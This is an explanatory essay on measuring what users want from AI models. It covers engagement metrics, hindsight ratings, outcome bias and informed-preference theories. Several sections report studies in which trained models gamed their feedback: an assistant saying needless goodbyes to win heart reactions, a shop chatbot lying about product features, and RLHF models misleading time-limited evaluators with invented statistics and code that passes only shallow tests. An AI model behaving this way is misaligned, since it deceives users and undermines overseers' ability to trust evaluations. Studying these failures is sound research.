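These figures are better read as a ranking of signals than as real frequencies, because the starting value of 0.5 was an assumption. To estimate how behaviour differs between valued and unvalued items, Milli and colleagues compared notifications chosen by an algorithm with others sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones. They call this step a heuristic. They checked the results by judging whether the ordering of behaviours looked sensible. They mention agreement with users' survey answers as a further test of validity, but did not run that test.

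The anchor also determines what the method measures. Users click "See less often" on the spot, knowing only what they have just read. They won't click it on a false story they believe, or on a video they can't resist and will regret. The method can make weighing clicks against replies much less arbitrary, but the resulting "value" is still close to immediate approval.

### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether a feed built on behaviour gives people what they say they want. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants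 saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and stated preference therefore agreed weakly on tweets in general and disagreed on political tweets.

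Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to users' stated preferences. This is fair for the political tweets, but it is a strong claim about the feed as a whole, which participants slightly preferred.

The content of the tweets may explain why politics was different. Participants judged that authors in the engagement-based selection expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and the tweets made readers angrier (0.27). Among political tweets alone, the increase in authors' anger was 0.75. People reply to and share things that make them angry, so an algorithm that counts replies as approval will show them more of those things. Readers also reported feeling somewhat happier with the engagement-based tweets (0.12), so the ranking did not select only unpleasant tweets.

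In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking by stated preference can therefore have a drawback for people who want a feed to expose them to opposing views. There may also have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and about half of them had already been selected for engagement.

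The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. More importantly, the survey collected another immediate judgement, which participants made without knowing how they would feel after an hour of reading such tweets. The audit shows that behaviour and immediate approval can differ, but not which is closer to considered judgement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) have returned to the question on X, as Twitter is now called. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* compares the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with what the ranking amplifies.

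### Love reactions to a chat assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, is a rare account of what happens when a company optimises a chat assistant for a signal from its users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers chose this signal because it was plainly positive, available in large numbers and correlated with whether people kept using the product. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one.

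New users who gave Love reactions to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active again between days 8 and 14. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of returning, after adjusting for factors such as how many messages the person had sent. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already like the assistant may both give Love reactions and come back. The link is also weak for changes as small as those in the study. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of Love reactions, whereas the largest improvement in the study was 0.028 percentage points. That would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, even if Love reactions caused people to return.

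Han and colleagues trained a language model to predict the probability that a message would receive a Love reaction (a heart). They used it to score ten successive versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 requests, then compared the scores with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, high enough for developers to forecast a new version's effect on Love reactions before releasing it. But both the forecast and the outcome measured Love reactions, so the correlation doesn't show whether users were more satisfied or better served. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict this way.

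The researchers then used the Love predictor as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness (fixed weight 0.7) and safety (fixed weight 0.3). They trained three assistants, giving the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each on at least a million requests from the public.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
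|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The assistant trained with the heaviest weight on hearts therefore started saying goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it told them to take care and have a fantastic day, then said goodbye again at every turn. Both Love-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, but their answers did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

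The smaller gain, of 9.7%, is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and the true range is probably wider because the calculation treats every request as independent, when many came from the same people. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from a model trained on the choices of paid annotators. The 16% drop therefore means that one proxy for preference fell as another rose. Defenders of user feedback could argue that the annotators were wrong, but that is hard to sustain when the assistant says goodbye to people who have just said hello.

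A Love reaction is a behaviour, but it takes only a brief press on a screen, so the cheap-talk argument applies to it almost as much as to a rating. The study also shows that behavioural signals can conflict. An assistant that keeps ending the conversation may get more Love reactions but shorter sessions, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that such tricks may harm engagement in the long run.

### Temptation, habit and lack of alternatives

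The time and money users spend on an AI system are better evidence of what they want than heart reactions, because users give something up. Still, this shows only that they wanted the system enough to give that up at that moment.

Temptation is one reason that may not be enough. In figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. These people gave up money and health to smoke, so by the test of sacrifice they had revealed a strong preference for smoking. But their attempts to quit were also behaviour, and those suggest the opposite preference. Beshears and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't be taken at face value but should be given some weight, and point out that people can act for show just as they can talk for show. In one company, two-thirds of the employees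 surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Their stated plans were a poor guide to what they would do, but they may still have been unhappy with how much they saved.

A habitual user may return without deciding to. Someone who opens the same assistant every morning may have compared it with others once, a year ago, or never. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model and note that it may play a major part in overuse. In the model, returns are a more reliable measure than session length because system 2 decides whether to visit. That reason no longer holds if visiting becomes automatic.

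Lack of alternatives corresponds to a low *W* in the model. A user with few alternatives will come back for content of very low value, as long as it is better than what else she has. For example, an employee might use a particular assistant all day because the firm has blocked the others. The firm and the developer could learn very little from that use about whether the assistant was any good.

An evaluator can reduce some of these problems by changing the conditions of choice. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that set no default and required new employees to say whether they wanted to join the savings plan. About 95% made a decision, and enrolment was between the levels under the two defaults, somewhat closer to automatic enrolment. An evaluator of assistants could similarly ask subscribers to choose between two products at renewal, at the same price, after they had used both.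 That choice would be much better evidence than a payment that recurs until somebody cancels it. PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, collected evidence on willingness to pay and engagement.

Beshears and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people, who have had time to learn from their mistakes. This works for late fees, which arrive every month with the amount printed on the bill. It works less well for advice about a career or a marriage, which most people seek only a few times and which may go wrong for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Someone who follows bad advice may never face the same choice again. Her later behaviour then won't show what she learned, so an evaluator would have to ask her.

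## Hindsight judgement: asking again after the consequences

An evaluator collects hindsight judgements by asking the same person about the same response twice, once when they read it and again after some of its consequences. The person bases the second judgement only on what they have learned by then, whereas an informed judgement would use all the relevant facts. The woman who sent her friend a cold message will find out how the friend replied. If the friend is too hurt to mention the hospital, the woman won't know about it when she judges the advice again, and may conclude that she was right to be firm. She also won't learn how her friend would have responded to a kinder message.

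The main argument for waiting is that someone who rates advice as soon as they read it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", develops this argument for preference fine-tuning. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects more from the television and so gives the assistant a higher immediate rating. A customer who gives the rating after finding out the actual resolution can take that into account.

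They also work out how much an early verdict can miss. Suppose each period after the advice brings a benefit between *r*min and *r*max, and a benefit *t* periods away counts for γ^*t* as much as one now, where γ is below 1. If an evaluator asks after *N* periods, the periods still to come can change the difference in value between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ)

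With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when the evaluator asks at once, about 1.1 after 20 periods and less than 0.05 after 50. The largest possible difference is 10, so an immediate verdict could miss almost all of it. The result assumes that people correctly judge what they have seen so far, apart from random error, and the main objections to hindsight judgement are to this assumption.

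### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated online shop. In each scenario, a customer needs one product, such as a television, and has three to choose from. Each product has a price and eight features, which only the shop's chatbot can see. The customer has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. After questioning the chatbot, the customer buys one of the three or leaves.

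Because the researchers know every feature, they can calculate how well the customer did. They call this true utility:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

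A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers during training. For immediate feedback, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. For hindsight feedback, it decided what to buy and learned about the result, such as whether the product met the requirement, before comparing the shops. The researchers used these comparisons to train two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

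In the simulation, customers of a version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the same model was trained with hindsight, its customers' average utility was 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 Americans online and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. Each person went through one shopping scenario, in which they chose questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

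| System trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The system trained on immediate feedback scored 0.05 points higher in the immediate ratings and 1.06 points lower in hindsight. With about 100 people per system, the first gap is roughly a third of its standard error, so an evaluator with only the immediate ratings should have called it a tie. The second gap is far too large to be due to chance.

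Liang and colleagues also tested whether people's immediate ratings correlated with their true utility. The correlation was significant for the system trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). The paper gives no correlation coefficients, but with 100 people per system these p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, ignoring the sign. Even with the larger correlation, immediate ratings would account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well customers did. The difference between the systems fits the argument about expectations, since customers can predict the outcome better when the chatbot tells the truth.

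### Limits of the simulated shop

The experiment shows that two systems can get the same immediate ratings but very different ratings in hindsight. The shop suits this test because the researchers know the right answer and can check that the later ratings move towards it. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that one system had customers who rate more generously.

The experiment can't show how often this happens with real assistants. Customers in the shop had no way to check the chatbot's claims, whereas a real shopper can usually read the product description. Participants were also trying to meet a requirement the researchers had set, and spent none of their own money. Other researchers have since looked for regret in real conversations with assistants.

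Hindsight in the shop was also unusually clear. Half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, so they gave their "later" verdict moments after the first, once they had read a message with the fact that mattered most. Luck didn't affect the result, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. If the customer followed the chatbot's advice and ended up with the wrong television, the advice was bad. People who act on advice about a job or a friendship rarely get such a clear result.

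Even in this simple setting, hindsight missed some bad advice. In one example, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a simulated customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the expensive one and would have seen no reason to complain, since its racks were adjustable. Similarly, a customer who left because the chatbot wrongly said that nothing in the shop was suitable would not have discovered the error. Informed judgement would catch both errors, because it would include the facts about the products that the customer didn't buy.

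### The BITE field study

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected second ratings from people using assistants in their own lives. They built BITE, a Chrome extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation falls under one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks the user to rate it on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.

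BITE then waits for a sign that the user has acted. For example, someone who asked ChatGPT where to go on holiday might later open a booking confirmation in Gmail. If the email is on the same topic and uses enough of the same words as the conversation, BITE shows the user the original exchange and asks for a new rating. The word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either, and it must exceed 0.5.

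This test is demanding because an email containing 100 different words could never match a conversation containing 300, even if every word in the email also appeared in the conversation. And a match doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The changes were mostly for the worse:

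| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change (points out of 5) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The p-values also suggest that the changes came from very few people. If 29 independent ratings of clarity had fallen and none had risen, the p-value would be tiny. The usual approximation gives 0.068 when four people's ratings all change in the same direction. The paper doesn't state what the test counted, but 0.068 would make sense if each participant counted once and only four changed their view of clarity.

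The missing follow-ups add to the uncertainty. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations that people rated twice, or 45%. The true share across all 182 conversations would be 18% if trust held steady in all the others and 79% if it fell in all of them. There is no good reason to think that the conversations without follow-ups were similar to the rest. BITE would miss advice that people acted on in person, advice they abandoned and advice whose effects took longer than two weeks. Homework help made up 69% of the captured conversations, and its consequences rarely appear in email.

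The study also had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a triggering event. Some ratings change whenever people answer twice, and ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise. One participant reported that the repeated questions had made her more critical of flattering answers, so asking again may itself have lowered some ratings.

The interviews are more helpful for understanding why people changed their minds. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then lowered her rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project with an assistant and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both had checked the answer against other sources, so their second ratings reflected new information as much as the consequences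 of acting on the answer. BITE shows that an evaluator can collect hindsight judgements in everyday life, but it is too small to establish how often they differ from immediate ones, or by how much.

### Experienced and remembered utility

People judge past experiences from memory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, how good or bad each moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, how the person evaluates the whole episode later. His research found that people base the later evaluation mostly on the most intense moment and the end, and give little weight to how long the experience lasted. This is called the peak-end rule.

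In an experiment published in 1993, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it in for 30 more while the water became slightly warmer but still hurt. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute of both trials and 6 for the extra half-minute of the long one. If we count in ten-second periods, the short trial contains 6 × 8 = 48 units of pain and the long one contains 48 + 3 × 6 = 66. But the pain at the worst and final moments averages 8 in the short trial and 7 in the long one.

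If people remember conversations with an assistant in the same way, a warm closing message could improve the later rating of a frustrating conversation. Users might also forgive an assistant for taking twelve exchanges over something that needed three, because they forget how long it took. Hindsight judgement would then be poor at detecting the drawn-out content that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Evaluators can guard against this by recording the time spent or asking for brief ratings during the conversation.

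Neither kind of utility is obviously the right one to count. The user lived through every minute, but she will rely on her memory when she decides whether to ask the assistant again. The choice between them matters most when the user comes for the conversation itself, as with companionship or tutoring. When someone asks which dishwasher to buy, how the conversation felt matters much less than how well the dishwasher works.

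### Adapting to a choice and justifying it

People also come to like what they have chosen. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep and then rated them all again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Critics later pointed out that part of this shift would appear even if nobody changed their mind, because first ratings contain random error and the choice gives further evidence of which product the person already preferred.

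Suppose someone moves to another city on an assistant's advice. A year later, she has made friends there and has good reasons to tell herself she was right to go. She might have been just as content if the assistant had advised her to stay. If most people end up satisfied either way, hindsight ratings will make good and bad advisers look more alike than they are.

The life she has grown to enjoy is a real benefit, but her rating is weak evidence that the advice was better than the alternative. To find out whether it was, an evaluator would need to compare her with similar people who received different advice, ideally assigned at random. Even then, the comparison would fail if everyone credited the assistant for how well they themselves had adapted.

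### Outcome bias

The objection with the most direct experimental support is that people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, call this outcome bias. In one of their scenarios, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision in two versions of the scenario, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

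The students knew the odds, and the researchers had asked them to judge the quality of the thinking. This separates outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result makes people overestimate how predictable it was.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart scenario with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was larger when the physician had made the decision than when the patient had. That is a little worrying for evaluations of assistants, because a user who rates advice is also judging someone else's part in her own result.

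People disagree about whether it is an error to judge a decision by its outcome. Most of the few students whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but their own ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. But most of their participants said that outcomes should count, and the average answer was about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. Still, the result suggests that many people don't separate good advice from advice that worked.

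Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can also reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. Users are often in this position, because an assistant may not say how likely its advice is to work. It is a mistake to mark the advice down for a bad result when the user already knows the odds. Baron and Hershey tested only judgements of other people's decisions, so their experiments don't show how strongly the same bias affects people's judgements of their own.

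### When sound advice gets a poor rating

Suppose a man's laptop breaks. A new one costs $600. A repair costs $150 and works 80% of the time, and the repaired machine would suit him just as well as a new one. An assistant explains the odds and recommends trying the repair first. That plan's expected cost is $150 + 0.2 × $600 = $270, which is $330 less than buying a new laptop straight away.

The user rates the advice 4 out of 5 and pays for the repair, but it fails. He then buys a new laptop, which brings his total spending to $750, and two weeks later he rates the same advice 2. His lower rating accurately reflects his disappointment, but it is a poor measure of the advice, because the assistant had told him that one repair in five fails.

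Averaging over many users is the simplest remedy. Suppose the repair works for 80% of users, who rate the advice 5 in hindsight, and fails for the rest, who rate it 2. The average will approach 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 as more users rate it. A rival assistant always recommends a new laptop, and its users always rate it 4. The chance that the repair advice scores lower than the rival is 20% with one user, 12% with ten, and less than 0.1% with a hundred.

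But averaging removes only the effect of luck. If users whose repair works also give 4, because they got what they expected, the average for the repair advice falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. The rival now scores higher, and a larger sample won't correct the error. Its users never discover that a repair would probably have worked, so they have nothing to regret. Hindsight ratings can therefore favour cautious advice when users don't see its drawbacks.

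Baron and Hershey found something similar when they had people rate a choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated taking the gamble at 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost, which averages 4.7 when weighted by the odds. They rated choosing the certain $200 at about 10.5 on average, although the gamble's expected value is higher, at $240. Some of that gap may reflect a reasonable preference for certainty rather than bias.

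Showing people the odds helps them recognise bad luck and corrects any false belief that the failure was likely. It does not fully remove outcome bias, because participants in both studies knew the odds and still showed it. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the point of view of the person who made it, using only what was known at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced the bias by drawing attention to people's intentions before others judged their decisions.

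An evaluator could adapt these ideas by asking users two questions: how did things turn out, and was the advice sensible given the odds? The man with the broken laptop might answer "badly" to the first and "yes" to the second. The evaluator should also follow up with a random sample of users instead of waiting for complaints, since people with bad results may be more likely to come forward. A random sample can also be used to correct the cheaper immediate ratings statistically.

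## Informed judgement: what people would prefer if they knew more

An informed judgement can account for mistakes that a user would never discover herself, such as the shop chatbot's false claim about dishwasher racks. If somebody can establish the facts, an evaluator can collect an informed judgement without waiting to see the consequences.

Nobody has all the relevant facts about a piece of advice, so an evaluator who wants to measure informed judgement has to estimate a verdict that nobody has given. Philosophers have long worked on the same problem, because many of them define what is good for a person as what she would want if she were fully informed.

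### Three definitions

John Stuart Mill proposed finding the better of two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, states the idea behind this competent-judges test more generally: if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of the two. An evaluator can apply a rough version of the test to two AI assistants by asking only people who have used both to compare them.

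In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is roughly as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. Suppose a user wants her assistant never to suggest generic medicines, because she thinks they contain less of the active ingredient. Her desire fails Brandt's test if it fades once she has taken in the evidence that they contain the same amount, but passes if it persists because she finds the familiar box reassuring.

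*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the most exact version of this idea. It describes an actual person, A, and an idealised version of her, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws of nature that apply to them. The question is what A+ would want A to want, or to pursue, if A+ were to find herself in A's position.

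Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus would still want Lonnie to drink them.

A+ would want different things for herself than for A. Railton points out that A+ has no use for more information, because she already has all of it, but she may well want A to get some. Suppose a woman filling in her first tax return asks an assistant which expenses she can deduct. Her fully informed self already knows the rules, so for herself she would prefer a one-line reply, or none. But she would want the woman confused by the form to get an explanation with examples. In the common notation, the advisor judges with full information, but the response has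 to serve a person whose information is I.

### Why informed preferences should count for more

David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" challenged the whole approach. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch, because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and a better battery would make no difference. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first, unless the theorist secretly has an independent idea of the right answer.

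Sobel replies that a desire formed on false information is for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not as it really is. Information gives her an accurate forecast of what she is choosing. He compares this with a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse people's palates between flavours and vary the order. They can design the tasting without knowing which flavour anyone ought to like.

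This is also the best argument for using informed judgement to evaluate assistants. If a user approves an answer because it cites a court ruling that doesn't exist, her approval rests on a false belief about the answer. Evaluators can make this argument without settling what well-being is. They need only the claim that a person's preferences are evidence of her welfare, which Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes from the stronger claim that satisfying those preferences constitutes her welfare.

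### Can one mind compare all the options?

Sobel himself raised one of the main objections to full information in a 1994 paper. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, outlines the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge which of several lives would be best for her, the informed self must know what each would be like to live. Some experiences teach this only to the people who have them.
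2. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But earlier experiences change later ones. Someone who remembers many first kisses, to use Sobel's example, can't experience the next as a person who had never kissed anyone would.
3. She might instead forget each life before starting the next. She would then judge each one with incomplete information, and her verdicts from different times might conflict.
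4. Therefore no single point of view gives her an accurate impression of all the lives at once.

The post replies that the argument works only if the judge never makes a mistake, and that a rough ranking would do for most purposes. One commenter adds that if well-informed versions of the same person disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better. The more useful reply for an evaluator is to lower the standard for how much people must know. Fumagalli distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful thought about their options. He argues that objections like Sobel's apply only to ideal preferences.

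Choosing between two answers rarely involves comparing whole lives, so the reply mostly succeeds here. But premise 2 has a counterpart in ordinary pairwise comparison. Suppose a rater who doesn't understand compound interest reads two explanations of it and learns it from the first. She can no longer find out how well the second would have taught her. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly between the two explanations but doesn't remove it. An evaluator could give each explanation to a separate group of beginners and test what they learned, but then no individual would have compared the two.

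### Does the informed self speak for the actual one?

Connie Rosati's objection, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper, concerns the advisor's authority:

1. Whatever is good for a person must connect with what she cares about.
2. To understand her options fully, the advisor needs emotional capacities that she may lack.
3. Those capacities may lead the advisor to care about different things, and the person may not care what this changed version of herself wants.
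4. Therefore something can be what her advisor wants for her without being good for her.

The example is a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor would need empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If she has none, the advisor's wish that she be gentler may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one, the advisor would need a personality so changeable that it might have no preference of its own between them.

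Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor is impossible, and claims only that trying to imagine one runs into difficulties. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require the advisor to know everything there is to know. She might accept one that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to another of Rosati's objections, that these accounts identify people with their current motivations and so can't deal with questions about what kind of person to be. He counts a person's ideals among her motivations. A woman who is blunt but hopes to become kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to the gentler advisor.

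Sobel observes that we don't feel alienated from advice just because it rests on knowledge we lack. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. Such advice still has to fit what the person will enjoy. Sobel's observation seems right for restaurants, where the visitor soon finds out whether she agrees, but less certain for advice to change one's character.

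An evaluator can avoid much of Rosati's objection by giving the facts to the actual user and letting her decide. This limits the evaluation to facts she can take in, but the verdict will be hers rather than that of an imagined, fully informed version of her.

### The order in which facts arrive

The order in which people learn the same facts could change what they end up preferring. Suppose a rater learns that an answer about mortgages contains an invented quotation, and then that all its figures are correct. She may have stopped trusting the answer before she hears about the figures. Another rater hears about the figures first and treats the quotation as a slip. If this happens, there is no single answer to what a rater would prefer with all the facts, because the definition doesn't specify the order in which she learns them.

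Railton argues that we often know how one new fact would change someone's desires, so we could work towards full information one fact at a time. He acknowledges that this succeeds only if the order of the facts makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

An evaluation can address this by varying the order, as in Sobel's ice-cream tasting, and checking whether the winner changes. If it does, the result could be reported using an approach that Fumagalli attributes to the economists Bernheim and Rangel. They count one option as unambiguously better only if people never choose the other when both are available. When choices change with features of the situation that don't affect welfare, they treat the answer as indeterminate, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

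"Never" is too strict for a group of raters, but the same approach works with ranges. If 62% prefer an answer when they hear the good news first and 46% when they hear the bad news first, the evaluator should report both figures and declare no winner. If a rater still believes the mortgage figures are wrong after reading that a checker confirmed them, she is demonstrably mistaken, and the evaluator can reasonably ask her to look again.

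### Which facts are relevant

Anyone who asks for less than full information has to decide how much is enough. Fumagalli quotes McQuillin and Sugden's objection that terms such as "complete information" are "inescapably normative". He accepts that welfare judgements involve values as well as facts, but replies that the amount of information required can properly vary with the people involved and the choice they face.

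The case of the woman who quarrelled with her friend shows why this decision matters. If she knew that her friend was at a hospital, she would probably reject the cold message, but the assistant had no way of knowing this. The fact belongs in an evaluation of what would have been best for her. A fairer test of the assistant's advice would include only what the assistant knew or could have found out, such as the fact that it hadn't asked whether her friend might have had a reason. Evaluators should decide which facts to include before seeing which system that choice favours.

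### Raters who had the facts but not the time

People with access to the facts won't necessarily use them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who could check an answer but had only minutes to do it. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form of preference fine-tuning.

In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could also read the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and the evaluator, who could run it on their own test cases, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who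 knew the programming language Python. They paid more for correct verdicts.

The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare evaluators' accuracy before and after preference fine-tuning, using 250 questions per task. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once to score well on a predictor of Chatbot Arena votes and once on a predictor of people's verdicts on similar arguments. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

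| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, yet evaluators approved of them more often. With the question-answering model trained on verdicts, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

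Evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more errors after training, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. Rewarding true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

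The trained models' wrong answers looked better. The original question-answering model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, while the trained model's arguments consistently supported the wrong answer, using invented statistics or selective quotation. In programming, one trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its fault was easier to find because it often failed the evaluator's first test.

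Because evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Their programming result therefore shows what happens when training rewards shallow checking, and a developer with a better reward might avoid the problem. The result with Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because developers do use such votes.

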